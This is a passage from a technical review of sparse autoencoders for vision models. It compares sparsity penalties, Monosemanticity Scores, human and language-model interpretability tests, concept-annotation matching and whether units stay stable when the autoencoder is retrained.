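The off-support L1 penalty is the sum of the activations that Top-k is about to discard. The ratio penalty divides the sum of all activations, the L1 norm, by the square root of the sum of their squares, the L2 norm. In symbols, if a holds the activations before selection and z those after it, the penalties for one image are

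R₁ = ‖a − z‖₁ and R₂ = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂.

For example, let k be 2 and the activations be 5, 4, 1 and 1. The off-support penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The ratio is 11/√43, or 1.68, and its square, 2.8, is a rough count of the active units. If the activations were 6, 3, 0 and 0, the off-support penalty would be 0 and the squared ratio would be 1.8. Doubling every activation doubles the off-support penalty but doesn't change the ratio, so the ratio penalty doesn't cause shrinkage merely by rewarding smaller activations.

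Penalising activations that Top-k discards still changes which images a unit is selected for, because the unit uses the same encoder weights for every image. Lowering its response to images for which it just misses selection changes those weights.

Both penalties skip any unit that Top-k doesn't select for at least one image in the batch. The reconstruction error provides no gradient to such a unit, so a penalty could only make it less likely to activate.

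### What the penalties changed

Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 units on the activations of three image models: CLIP and SigLIP2, which were both trained on images and text, and a supervised vision transformer (ViT), which was trained on labelled images. They used two datasets, ImageNet and the more varied Open Images, and set k to 32, 64 or 128. All results are averages over three training runs.

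The table gives the mean Monosemanticity Score and the class purity on ImageNet. Purity is the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class, averaged over units.

| Image model | k | Score, Top-k alone | Score, off-support L1 | Score, ratio | Purity, Top-k alone | Purity, off-support L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
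| CLIP | 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.150 | 0.207 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.310 |
| SigLIP2 | 64 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.240 | 0.267 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.561 | 0.188 | 0.213 |
| Supervised ViT | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| Supervised ViT | 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 0.127 | 0.174 |
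| Supervised ViT | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

With Top-k alone, the score falls as k rises for all three models. Between k = 32 and k = 128, it falls by more than half for the supervised ViT but by less than 5% for SigLIP2.

The off-support penalty raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. At k = 32 on ImageNet, the gain was 0.128 for the supervised ViT, 0.028 for CLIP and 0.008 for SigLIP2. The ratio penalty usually helped less, and for SigLIP2 it made almost no difference.

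For CLIP, adding the off-support penalty at k = 64 gave a slightly higher score than halving k to 32 without the penalty (0.505 against 0.498). The penalised autoencoder also reconstructed more of the variance (82% against 78%). For the supervised ViT, halving k raised the score more than adding the penalty did.

For each penalty, Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength that scored best on validation images, among those that did not worsen reconstruction. This choice favours the penalties somewhat, but the final scores come from other images, and the class labels were never used to choose the strength. The gains also appeared on another dataset. Supervised-ViT autoencoders trained on ImageNet with k = 32 scored 0.261 on Open Images without a penalty and 0.360 with the off-support penalty.

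Without a penalty, the example images that activated a unit of the supervised ViT most strongly tended to show the same thing, but those that activated it most weakly did not. With the off-support penalty, the weakly activating images were more often of the same kind as well, which makes a unit easier to name.

For SigLIP2 on ImageNet with k = 64, the off-support penalty reduced the number of dead units from 200 with Top-k alone to 158, while the ratio penalty raised it to 238. The supervised ViT had no dead units on ImageNet in any condition.

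Penalising every unit, including those that Top-k had not selected anywhere in the batch, was far more harmful. For CLIP on Open Images with k = 32, it raised the number of dead units under the off-support penalty from 40 to 2,514, almost a third of the layer. That result comes from one run, but the number of dead units also increased in most of the other configurations.

Another test compared the off-support penalty, which applies L1 only to the unselected activations, with an L1 penalty on all activations. The full penalty damaged reconstruction at much lower strengths, and its best Monosemanticity Score was lower. So L1 seems to work better when it suppresses only the activations that the decoder doesn't use.

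### How much of this is due to sparsity

The experiments with a fixed k, the limit on active units, are better evidence that sparsity pressure makes units more selective, because the image model, the data and the number of units also stay the same. Changing k leaves more room for other explanations, particularly for class purity.

With 8,192 units and k = 32, an average unit is active for about 195 of the 50,000 validation images. Each ImageNet class has only 50 of those images, so at most 26% of the unit's images can share a class. The limit falls to 13% at k = 64 and 6% at k = 128. The supervised ViT's purities with Top-k alone are almost the same as these limits, at 24%, 13% and 6.5%. Units differ in how often they are active, so the average purity can exceed the limit for an average unit, as it does for SigLIP2. Still, much of the fall in purity occurs because the average unit is active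 for more images as k increases, while each class still has only 50. A unit that responds to dogs in general would also have low purity, because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds.

With the penalty, the supervised ViT's purity at k = 32 reaches 38%. By the same arithmetic, this is possible only if many units are active on fewer images than the average of 195, or if some images activate fewer than 32 units. The penalty may therefore have raised purity partly by spreading activity less evenly over units. Jacquier and colleagues do not report how often each unit is active.

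Differences between the three image models are harder to interpret because each model supplied the embeddings used to compute its own score, and the same units can score very differently under another encoder. When Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's neurons with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the average score rose from 0.0135 to 0.48. The average for the autoencoder of the same width rose from 0.12 to 0.59.

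*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) traces this to how similar images are in general under each encoder. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, another image-and-text model, and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The Monosemanticity Score followed the same order, whichever model the autoencoder had been trained on. A score of 0.5 could therefore indicate a clear preference when measured with DINOv3 but none when measured with CLIP.

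Class purity, which uses the same labels for every model, ranks the models differently from the Monosemanticity Score. At k = 32 without a penalty, the supervised ViT has the lowest Monosemanticity Score of the three models. But it has the highest class purity when each image is weighted by its activation, at 0.417, compared with 0.358 for SigLIP2 and 0.290 for CLIP. Class purity isn't a neutral test either, because a model trained on class labels may have activations that follow classes especially well.

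Using a model's own embeddings also makes the score partly circular. The autoencoder rebuilds each embedding by adding decoder vectors, so two images that activate the same unit share a component. If that component makes up a quarter of the squared length of both embeddings, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to it and to each other, the similarity is 0.25. The ratio penalty concentrates each code on a few strong units, so it could raise the score in this way without making the images look more alike. The purity gains avoid this problem because they do not depend on any embedding.

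The score also depends on the layer. With DINOv2 as the scoring encoder and the same width and sparsity, Pach and colleagues found a mean score of 0.03 for units from CLIP's layer 11 and 0.15 for those from layer 23. The earlier layer may contain fewer clear concepts. But the score could also be too low for the concepts it does contain, since a curve detector responds to cups, wheels and faces, whose DINOv2 embeddings are probably not similar.

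*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how the image model affects the concepts an autoencoder finds. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, one CLIP unit responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons, and another to Brazilian scenes and symbols. The closest DINOv2 units did not respond reliably to the same things, and the candidate for "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions, though they compared selected units and not whole layers.

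### Testing a unit by changing it

Activation-trained autoencoders allow a test that does not depend on image similarity. If a unit stands for blue feathers, lowering its activation should make the image model behave as if the feathers were less blue. Stevens and colleagues encode the model's activations, change one unit, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The new activations are

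x′ = x + (h′ − h)d,

where x holds the original activations, h and h′ are the unit's old and new values, and d is its decoder vector. They then compare the output for x′ with the output for x.

One CLIP unit active for a picture of a blue jay responded most strongly to images showing blue feathers. Reducing its activation changed a classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a DINOv2 unit for sand in every part of a beach picture changed the labels of the "sand" areas to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

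Both results support the names and show that the direction affects the output. However, Stevens and colleagues chose the units by hand and rely mainly on such examples. They don't report what share of units would pass the test, or how often changing an arbitrary unit would have a similar effect.

Pach and colleagues tested more units, using LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a one-word description, repeating this for 1,000 autoencoder units and setting one unit to a high value each time. They then used CLIP to compare each answer with the 16 images that activated the unit most. The average similarity was 0.212 without raising the unit's value and 0.259 with it raised. ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.283 to their correct class names and 0.185 to random ones. On average, raising a unit's value moved the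 answer well towards what its images showed, but many of the units may have had no such effect.

When editing a unit changes the model's label or word, it can still be unclear which visual property the unit represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore turn the edited activations back into a picture. In one example, the images that activated a unit most strongly suggested that it could represent pale tail feathers, a raised tail or a bird in flight. Increasing the unit's activation made the tail whiter, which favoured pale tail feathers.

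They tested whether such edited pictures help predict a unit's activity. They showed an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, two similar new images and asked it to choose the one that activated the unit more. For units trained on DINOv3's activations for bird photographs, it was right 73.0% of the time after seeing images with high and low activations, and 74.8% after also seeing the edited pictures. Adding the edited pictures raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and image model, usually by one or two percentage points.

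Editing a unit did not always change its response as intended. For autoencoders trained on the activations for small image patches, the response changed in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. This rose to 87.0% for autoencoders trained on the model's summary of the whole image, but those edits combined the decoder vectors of many patch units. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limits of both the autoencoder and the network that generates the pictures, so a misleading picture does not necessarily mean the unit has no clear meaning.

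## Whether people and labelled concepts confirm that a unit has one meaning

The images that activate a unit most strongly can suggest a name for it, but testing the name requires other images. Researchers have asked people and language models to predict how a unit responds to new images, and have compared units with concepts that people had labelled in advance.

### How a precise unit can have the wrong name

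Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images, 500 of which show birds, and a unit is active for 50 images, all of birds. Someone who looks at the nine images that activate it most strongly sees only birds and names the unit "bird". But the unit is inactive for the other 450 bird images, so anyone who relies on the name and uses the unit to detect birds will miss 90% of them.

Precision is the share of a unit's active images that show the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

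| Unit | Active images | Birds among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Broad | 5,000 | 500 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Close match | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

For all three units, the nine strongest images could all be birds. The narrow unit may still have one clear meaning, such as gulls in flight, in which case its low recall is a problem with the name rather than the unit. The Monosemanticity Score can't reveal a wrong name because it measures only how alike a unit's images are. Sparse training can also cause low recall, as in the absorption described earlier, where a general unit doesn't activate for cases that a more specific unit covers.

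### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Researchers first used the prediction task on neurons in ordinary image classifiers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly.

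In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were synthetic pictures optimised to activate the unit, accuracy was 82%. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, experts and lay people did not differ significantly. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones, and the difference was not significant.

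In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task to 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with natural example images was about 80% for every model, and neither larger models nor more training data improved it. These results come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images have extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the activations were less extreme.

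The easy version would not reveal that "bird" is the wrong name for the narrow unit in the bird example. A participant would see a gull that strongly activates the unit beside, say, a car that doesn't activate it at all. Someone who thinks the unit means "bird" would pick the gull and be right every time, because participants never see any of the 450 birds that don't activate the unit.

People can even beat chance without knowing what activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal little about what activates it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples.

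In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the transformer's score is 26 points above its new baseline, while the ResNet-50's is 23 points above its own.

### Where a unit responds and what it represents

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong image. Both tasks first show people nine images that strongly activate a unit, heatmaps of where the unit responds in those images, and a synthetic picture that activates it. In one task, people click where they expect the unit to respond in a new image. In the other, they describe the unit in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

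The location score compares the click with a heatmap of the new image. A click on the coldest spot scores 0, a click on a spot with average heat scores 50, and a click on the hottest spot scores 100. If 70% of the pixels are below the average, a pixel hotter than 85% of the image ranks halfway between the average and the maximum, so a click on it scores 75.

Random clicks would average 40 in this example because most of the image is below the average heat, although Colin and colleagues describe 50 as chance. The score is therefore somewhat biased against units that respond in a small area.

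They tested six vision transformers. Two were supervised, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, and four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from images alone or from images with text. For each model, they trained a Top-k autoencoder (k = 38) on the activations for image patches. For each of 559 images, they then tested the three units that contributed most to a classifier's decision. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

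| Image model | Location score | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Fit is the average CLIP similarity between a description and the image regions where the unit responds most. Descriptions paired with images for other units score 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

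ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. People were most confident about DINOv2's units, although these had the lowest location score and the least agreement. A person's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore weak evidence that its name is right.

The best predictor of a model's scores was how small an area of the image its units responded to. Across the six models, this correlated at 0.91 with the location score and 0.99 with the fit of the descriptions. With only six models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. Choosing units that mattered for classification may also have favoured the supervised models, which were trained to classify.

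All six autoencoders had the same k, and the study included neither a dense autoencoder nor the models' own neurons. It therefore compares image models at one level of sparsity and doesn't test whether sparsity makes units easier to name.

### A language model in place of the person

Testing thousands of units with human studies is too expensive, so researchers have looked for automated substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) calls this a move from human to "in-silico" psychophysics, meaning perception experiments run by computer.

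In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a method for language models in which GPT-4 writes an explanation of a unit and then uses it to predict the unit's activations on new text. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a later system, Delphi, cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by replacing the prediction step with a simpler detection task.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test. A model that handles images and text describes a unit, and a separate run ranks that description against four descriptions of other units. Random ranking would place the correct description third on average. The test covers only the 100 units with the highest Monosemanticity Scores, so it can't show whether a typical unit has a meaning. It may also be easy to pass if the other descriptions concern a different organ or type of scan.

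Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the simulation method to image models. Their autointerpretability score takes five steps:

1. They trained an autoencoder on an image model's activations for small patches of each image.
2. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA wrote a caption for every square.
3. For each unit, a language model read the captions for five strongly activating images, together with the unit's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposed what the squares with high activation had in common.
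4. The language model then used this explanation to predict the activation in every square of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions.
5. The unit's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In one example, the explanation was that the unit responds to green vegetation. The actual activations in the first five squares were 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, and the predicted activations were 9, 8, 4, 9 and 9. The correlation over all 160 squares was still 0.76, because correlation depends on the pattern of activations and not on their exact level.

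This procedure would also rarely reveal that the name in the bird example is wrong. If 5% of images show birds, five random images include no bird 77% of the time, so the test seldom includes a bird that doesn't activate the unit. The test is stricter on a data set such as CUB, which contains only birds.

Two checks suggest that the score measures something real. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the captions' content. They also gave 21 people a simplified version of the task, with activations shown on the images as low, medium or high. The participants judged ten images for each of two units, one for branches and one for water, and 16 of them gave usable explanations.

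For six of these 20 images, the true activation was zero everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. For the other 14, the language model's score for each image correlated at 0.62 with the participants' score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. Two easily named units also can't show whether the language model would rank units in the same order as people. The language model outscored the participants on both units, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

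### Scores at three levels of sparsity

Chiaburu and colleagues compared three types of autoencoder, each with 12,288 units. The first used ReLU units and an L1 penalty, the second used the Top-k rule, and the third used matching pursuit. Matching pursuit selects the unit whose decoder vector best matches the input, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats this on what remains, here 100 times.

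They trained each type of autoencoder on the activations of three models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT), using three data sets: CUB, 100 classes of ImageNet, and Caltech 101, which contains pictures of objects. The table averages the results over the nine combinations of model and data set. For each autoencoder, they scored the 200 units with the highest average activation among those active often enough.

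| Autoencoder | Units active per patch | Autointerpretability, mean | Autointerpretability, range | Monosemanticity Score, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50% | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.040 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.006 |

Units did not become steadily easier to explain as fewer of them were active. The sparsest type had the highest average autointerpretability score, but the type with intermediate sparsity had by far the lowest. The sparsest type scored higher than the L1 autoencoder in only six of the nine combinations.

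The L1 and Top-k autoencoders were hardly sparse in the usual sense. The L1 penalty was 0.00001, at least 100 times weaker than the range the paper gives as usual. The encoder also used batch normalisation, which centres each unit's input on its average and would by itself leave a ReLU unit active for roughly half of all patches. The L1 autoencoder is therefore close to the dense control that most studies of activation-trained autoencoders lack. The Top-k autoencoder kept about 2,458 units per patch, more than three times the number of values it had to reconstruct.

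Still, the comparison with matching pursuit doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the encoders differ too. In matching pursuit, a unit's activation depends on what earlier units have already reconstructed. Paiton and colleagues found that similar competition made units more selective, even with the same weights. Training one type of autoencoder at several levels of sparsity would separate the two effects.

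Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the L1 autoencoder with DINOv2's own neurons on bird images. In the final layer, the autoencoder's units scored 0.35 and the neurons scored 0.28. The difference was larger in layer 5 (0.40 against 0.28) and close to zero in layer 2. But most neurons in these earlier layers had no defined score because both their predicted and actual activations were zero. If the researchers started with 200 neurons, as they did elsewhere in the study, only 33 had a defined score in layer 5 and 19 in layer 2.

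### Why the standard metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated several other metrics for the same 27 autoencoders, including reconstruction quality, the share of active units, the largest overlap between two decoder vectors, and the distance from decoder vectors to the nearest real activations. Only three pairs of metrics had correlations beyond ±0.6, which they counted as high, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from the one expected. For example, sparser autoencoders had more overlap between decoder vectors. The autointerpretability score and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate highly with each other or with any other metric.

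They conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to verify that units are interpretable. That seems right, but part of the disagreement probably comes from how they calculated the Monosemanticity Score. They used the formula as Pach and colleagues printed it, which gives rarely active units scores close to zero. In all nine combinations, the score is highest for the L1 autoencoder, lower for Top-k and lowest for matching pursuit, which is also the order of their shares of active units. The score may therefore mainly reflect how often units are active.

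The choice of scoring encoder also distorts the scores. Chiaburu and colleagues used the ViT to score DINOv2's units, SigLIP to score the ViT's, and DINOv2 to score SigLIP's. Units scored with SigLIP got the highest scores and units scored with DINOv2 the lowest for every autoencoder and data set they used. Filus and Pokuciński found that image models differ in how similar they make all images look. This difference could produce the same order even if the units were equally coherent.

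### Training on patches or on whole images

Chiaburu and colleagues note that their patch-trained units have much lower Monosemanticity Scores (at most 0.11) than the image-trained units of Pach and colleagues (roughly 0.1 to 0.6). The score's formula could explain this gap, so the comparison doesn't show that training on patches makes units less coherent.

However, an image-level score is poorly suited to units trained on patches. Chiaburu and colleagues gave each image the unit's highest activation over all its patches. If patches were independent, a unit active in 0.8% of patches would be active somewhere in 87% of images with 256 patches each. Neighbouring patches are alike, so the real share is lower, but a unit that is active in few patches can still be active in many images. A unit for water may respond to a small pond behind a bird, even though the image as a whole looks like other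 pictures of birds.

The best test therefore depends on the training data. Asking people to click on a location suits units trained on patches, while whole-image labels suit units trained on a summary of the whole image.

### Comparing units with labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (2017), an early systematic comparison of single units with labelled concepts, counted how many visual concepts matched a unit in one layer of an image classifier. The count fell as the researchers rotated the layer's activations further. Godfrey and colleagues later used a similar test to study the effect of ReLUs. Such a count misses units for unlabelled concepts, as does Le and colleagues' search for a face unit.

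Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, applied the idea to autoencoders trained on whole-image activations of CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels were the 312 bird attributes in CUB, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They treated each unit as on or off for each image, and found the unit with the highest F1 score for each label.

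They also matched each label with small groups of units. Suppose that, of the 500 birds in the earlier example, one precise unit is active for 250 songbirds, another for 150 ducks and a third for 50 gulls. The songbird unit alone has an F1 of 0.67 for "bird". The three together miss only 50 birds and have an F1 of 0.95. To build a group, they pick the unit that best matches the label, remove the images it covers, and repeat the search on the rest. They stop when adding a unit no longer raises the F1, or at a set maximum, usually three.

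Groups of units matched the labels better than single units for every type of autoencoder. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units per label, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. These results support the view that sparse units carry labelled concepts but weaken the claim that one unit represents one concept. Even the groups scored well below linear classifiers that could use all of the image model's activations.

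Because larger autoencoders match labels better by chance, Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

### Changing one thing in the image

A unit can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labelled thing. One unit matched COCO's label "sports ball", and the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one of them contained no visible ball. The unit may have responded to tennis scenes rather than to balls.

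To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming striped. In 2,534 pairs, all the objects of one category disappear from a scene. For the bird pairs, their score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in the units matched to the added attribute and Δ_rem the average change in those matched to the removed one. A group counts as 1 if any of its units is active and as 0 otherwise. If the "striped" units switch on in 40% of pairs and the "plain" units switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The highest possible score is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where objects only disappear.

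On the edited pairs, trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than untrained autoencoders and random activations, which both scored close to zero. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over units, was nearly the same for all three. The edited pairs are therefore the better test of whether training has produced units that follow nameable properties.

The edits are not perfect, and on rechecking a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, the researchers rejected about 11%. Units matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also changed state in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Some of these changes may come from faults in the edited pictures, and others may occur because the units respond to more than their label.

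Autoencoders whose units matched labels better did not always respond better to edits. For Top-k autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder may be more likely to have a unit that matches a label only by coincidence.

Labels also contain errors. One group of units matched "orange upperparts", but three of its four strongest images showed birds that were orange underneath, so the units had apparently learned the colour without the body part. For "striped breast", one strongly activating bird had clear stripes but lacked the label. A unit can therefore score low because an annotator made a mistake, or because its concept is broader or narrower than the label.

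### Coherence without labels or another image model

Filus and Pokuciński's own measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, compares images by which of the autoencoder's units they activate, so it needs neither labels nor a separate scoring encoder. A unit counts as active for an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity between two images is the number of units active for both divided by the number active for at least one. If one image activates units 1, 2 and 3 and another activates units 1, 2 and 4, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it.

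The idea is that a unit for wings should usually be active together with units for beaks and feathers. But the tennis unit could also score well, because tennis scenes share courts, rackets and players. A unit for the colour red has a single meaning but could score poorly, because red things appear in very different scenes.

The score also tends to rise when fewer units are active, because any two images that activate a unit share at least that unit. If each image activates ten units, the minimum similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active units, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. This may partly explain the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found for Top-k autoencoders with k at 10.

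They compared the new score with the Monosemanticity Score unit by unit within each autoencoder. The correlation exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Two coherence measures can therefore agree well about single units for some image models. Chiaburu and colleagues compared averages for whole autoencoders, which does not test agreement about single units.

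Filus and Pokuciński then tested whether higher scores go with units that matter more for recognising a class. They trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder's activations for 100 classes of images, set the units most important for one class to zero, and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. For each image model, they correlated this drop with the average score of 18 autoencoders.

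| Image model | Units deleted | Correlation with the new score | Correlation with the Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

For all three models, deleting one unit reduced accuracy more in autoencoders with higher coherence scores. However, k could explain much of this. When only ten units are active, deleting one removes a large part of the code, and both coherence scores also tend to be higher. Comparing autoencoders with the same k would show whether coherence matters independently of k. The results also cover only the class whose units were deleted. If other classes lost as much accuracy, the deleted units would not be specific to that class.

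### Why studies favour different models and levels of sparsity

Klotz and colleagues varied k from 8 to 128 in Top-k autoencoders with 1,024 units trained on CLIP's activations. For birds, units matched labels best with k at 16 or 32. For COCO, the match was stable up to 32 and then worsened. By contrast, the Monosemanticity Score rises as k falls, even down to k = 1 in Pach and colleagues' results.

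The choice of metric probably explains this difference. F1 counts the images a unit misses, while similarity between the unit's images does not. In CUB, an image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so an average attribute is present in about 10% of images. With k at 8, an average unit is active for 0.8% of images and can cover at most 8% of the images with such an attribute. With k at 32, it can cover up to 30%. At higher values, recall is no longer the limit, so the worse match suggests that units also respond to images without the attribute. The best k therefore depends partly on how common the labelled concepts are.

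The studies also rank image models differently. Colin and colleagues found that people understood the units of a supervised ViT best and those of DINOv2 among the worst. Chiaburu and colleagues found that DINOv2's units had a higher average autointerpretability score than the ViT's with all three types of autoencoder. But they used a smaller DINOv2, captions instead of clicks, and the most active units instead of those most important for classification, and any of these differences could have reversed the order.

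The type of autoencoder also affects how the models rank. Of the three image models, SigLIP had the highest average autointerpretability score with the weak L1 penalty and the lowest with matching pursuit. A ranking based on one autoencoder per model, like that of Colin and colleagues, may therefore change with a different type of autoencoder or level of sparsity. Testing the same units with clicks, captions and labels would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric alone, but none of these studies did so.

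## Whether the units survive retraining, random controls and continuous concepts

A unit that people can name may still be an artifact of one training run of the autoencoder. If a second run on the same activations produces different but equally nameable units, two researchers could describe the same image model differently, and neither would be describing the features the model actually uses.

### Training the same autoencoder again

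Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested whether units survive retraining in image models. They trained each autoencoder four times on activations for ImageNet pictures, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Units have no fixed order, so the researchers paired those from two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired decoder vectors. This average is 1 when both runs learn identical sets of decoder vectors.

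For autoencoders with 2,000 units trained on DINOv2, the average was 0.54 with the Top-k rule and 0.71 with an L1 penalty. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1, so the runs had much in common. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that an average of 0.54 means half the units recur exactly and half are new. It could also mean that every unit recurs only roughly.

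Results from language models favour the first reading. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-k autoencoders with 32,768 units on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the units once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of the units were shared. For a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and poor matches.

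Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one run still had no match in the other eight. Some of these units had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to pick out the texts that activated the unit. The unit paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words. On average, units that recurred in more runs had better descriptions, so a good description is some evidence that a unit will recur, but far from a guarantee.

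The fraction of units shared between training runs fell when the autoencoder had more units or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. At the same sparsity, L1 autoencoders shared more units than Top-k ones, as they did in DINOv2. But the Top-k autoencoder reconstructed DINOv2's activations better, explaining 90% of the variance against 84% for L1, so better reconstruction doesn't imply more repeatable units.

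### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary decoder vector can point in any direction, including directions in which the image model has no activations. Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoder requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. If the only two activations were (4, 0) and (0, 2), a decoder vector could be (2, 1), halfway between them, but not (−2, 1) or (4, 2).

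DINOv2 produced over 250 million activations per pass through ImageNet, too many to average over directly. Fel and colleagues therefore replaced them with 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means. A relaxed version also lets each decoder vector move a short distance outside the hull:

D = WC + Λ.

Here the rows of D are the decoder vectors, the rows of C are the cluster centres, each row of W holds one unit's weights, and each row of Λ is a free correction with a fixed maximum length. The encoder and the Top-k rule are unchanged. The table gives the results for DINOv2. Convex NMF is an older factorisation method that also builds its dictionary from averages of the data.

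| Method | Variance reconstructed | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-k | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Top-k, relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

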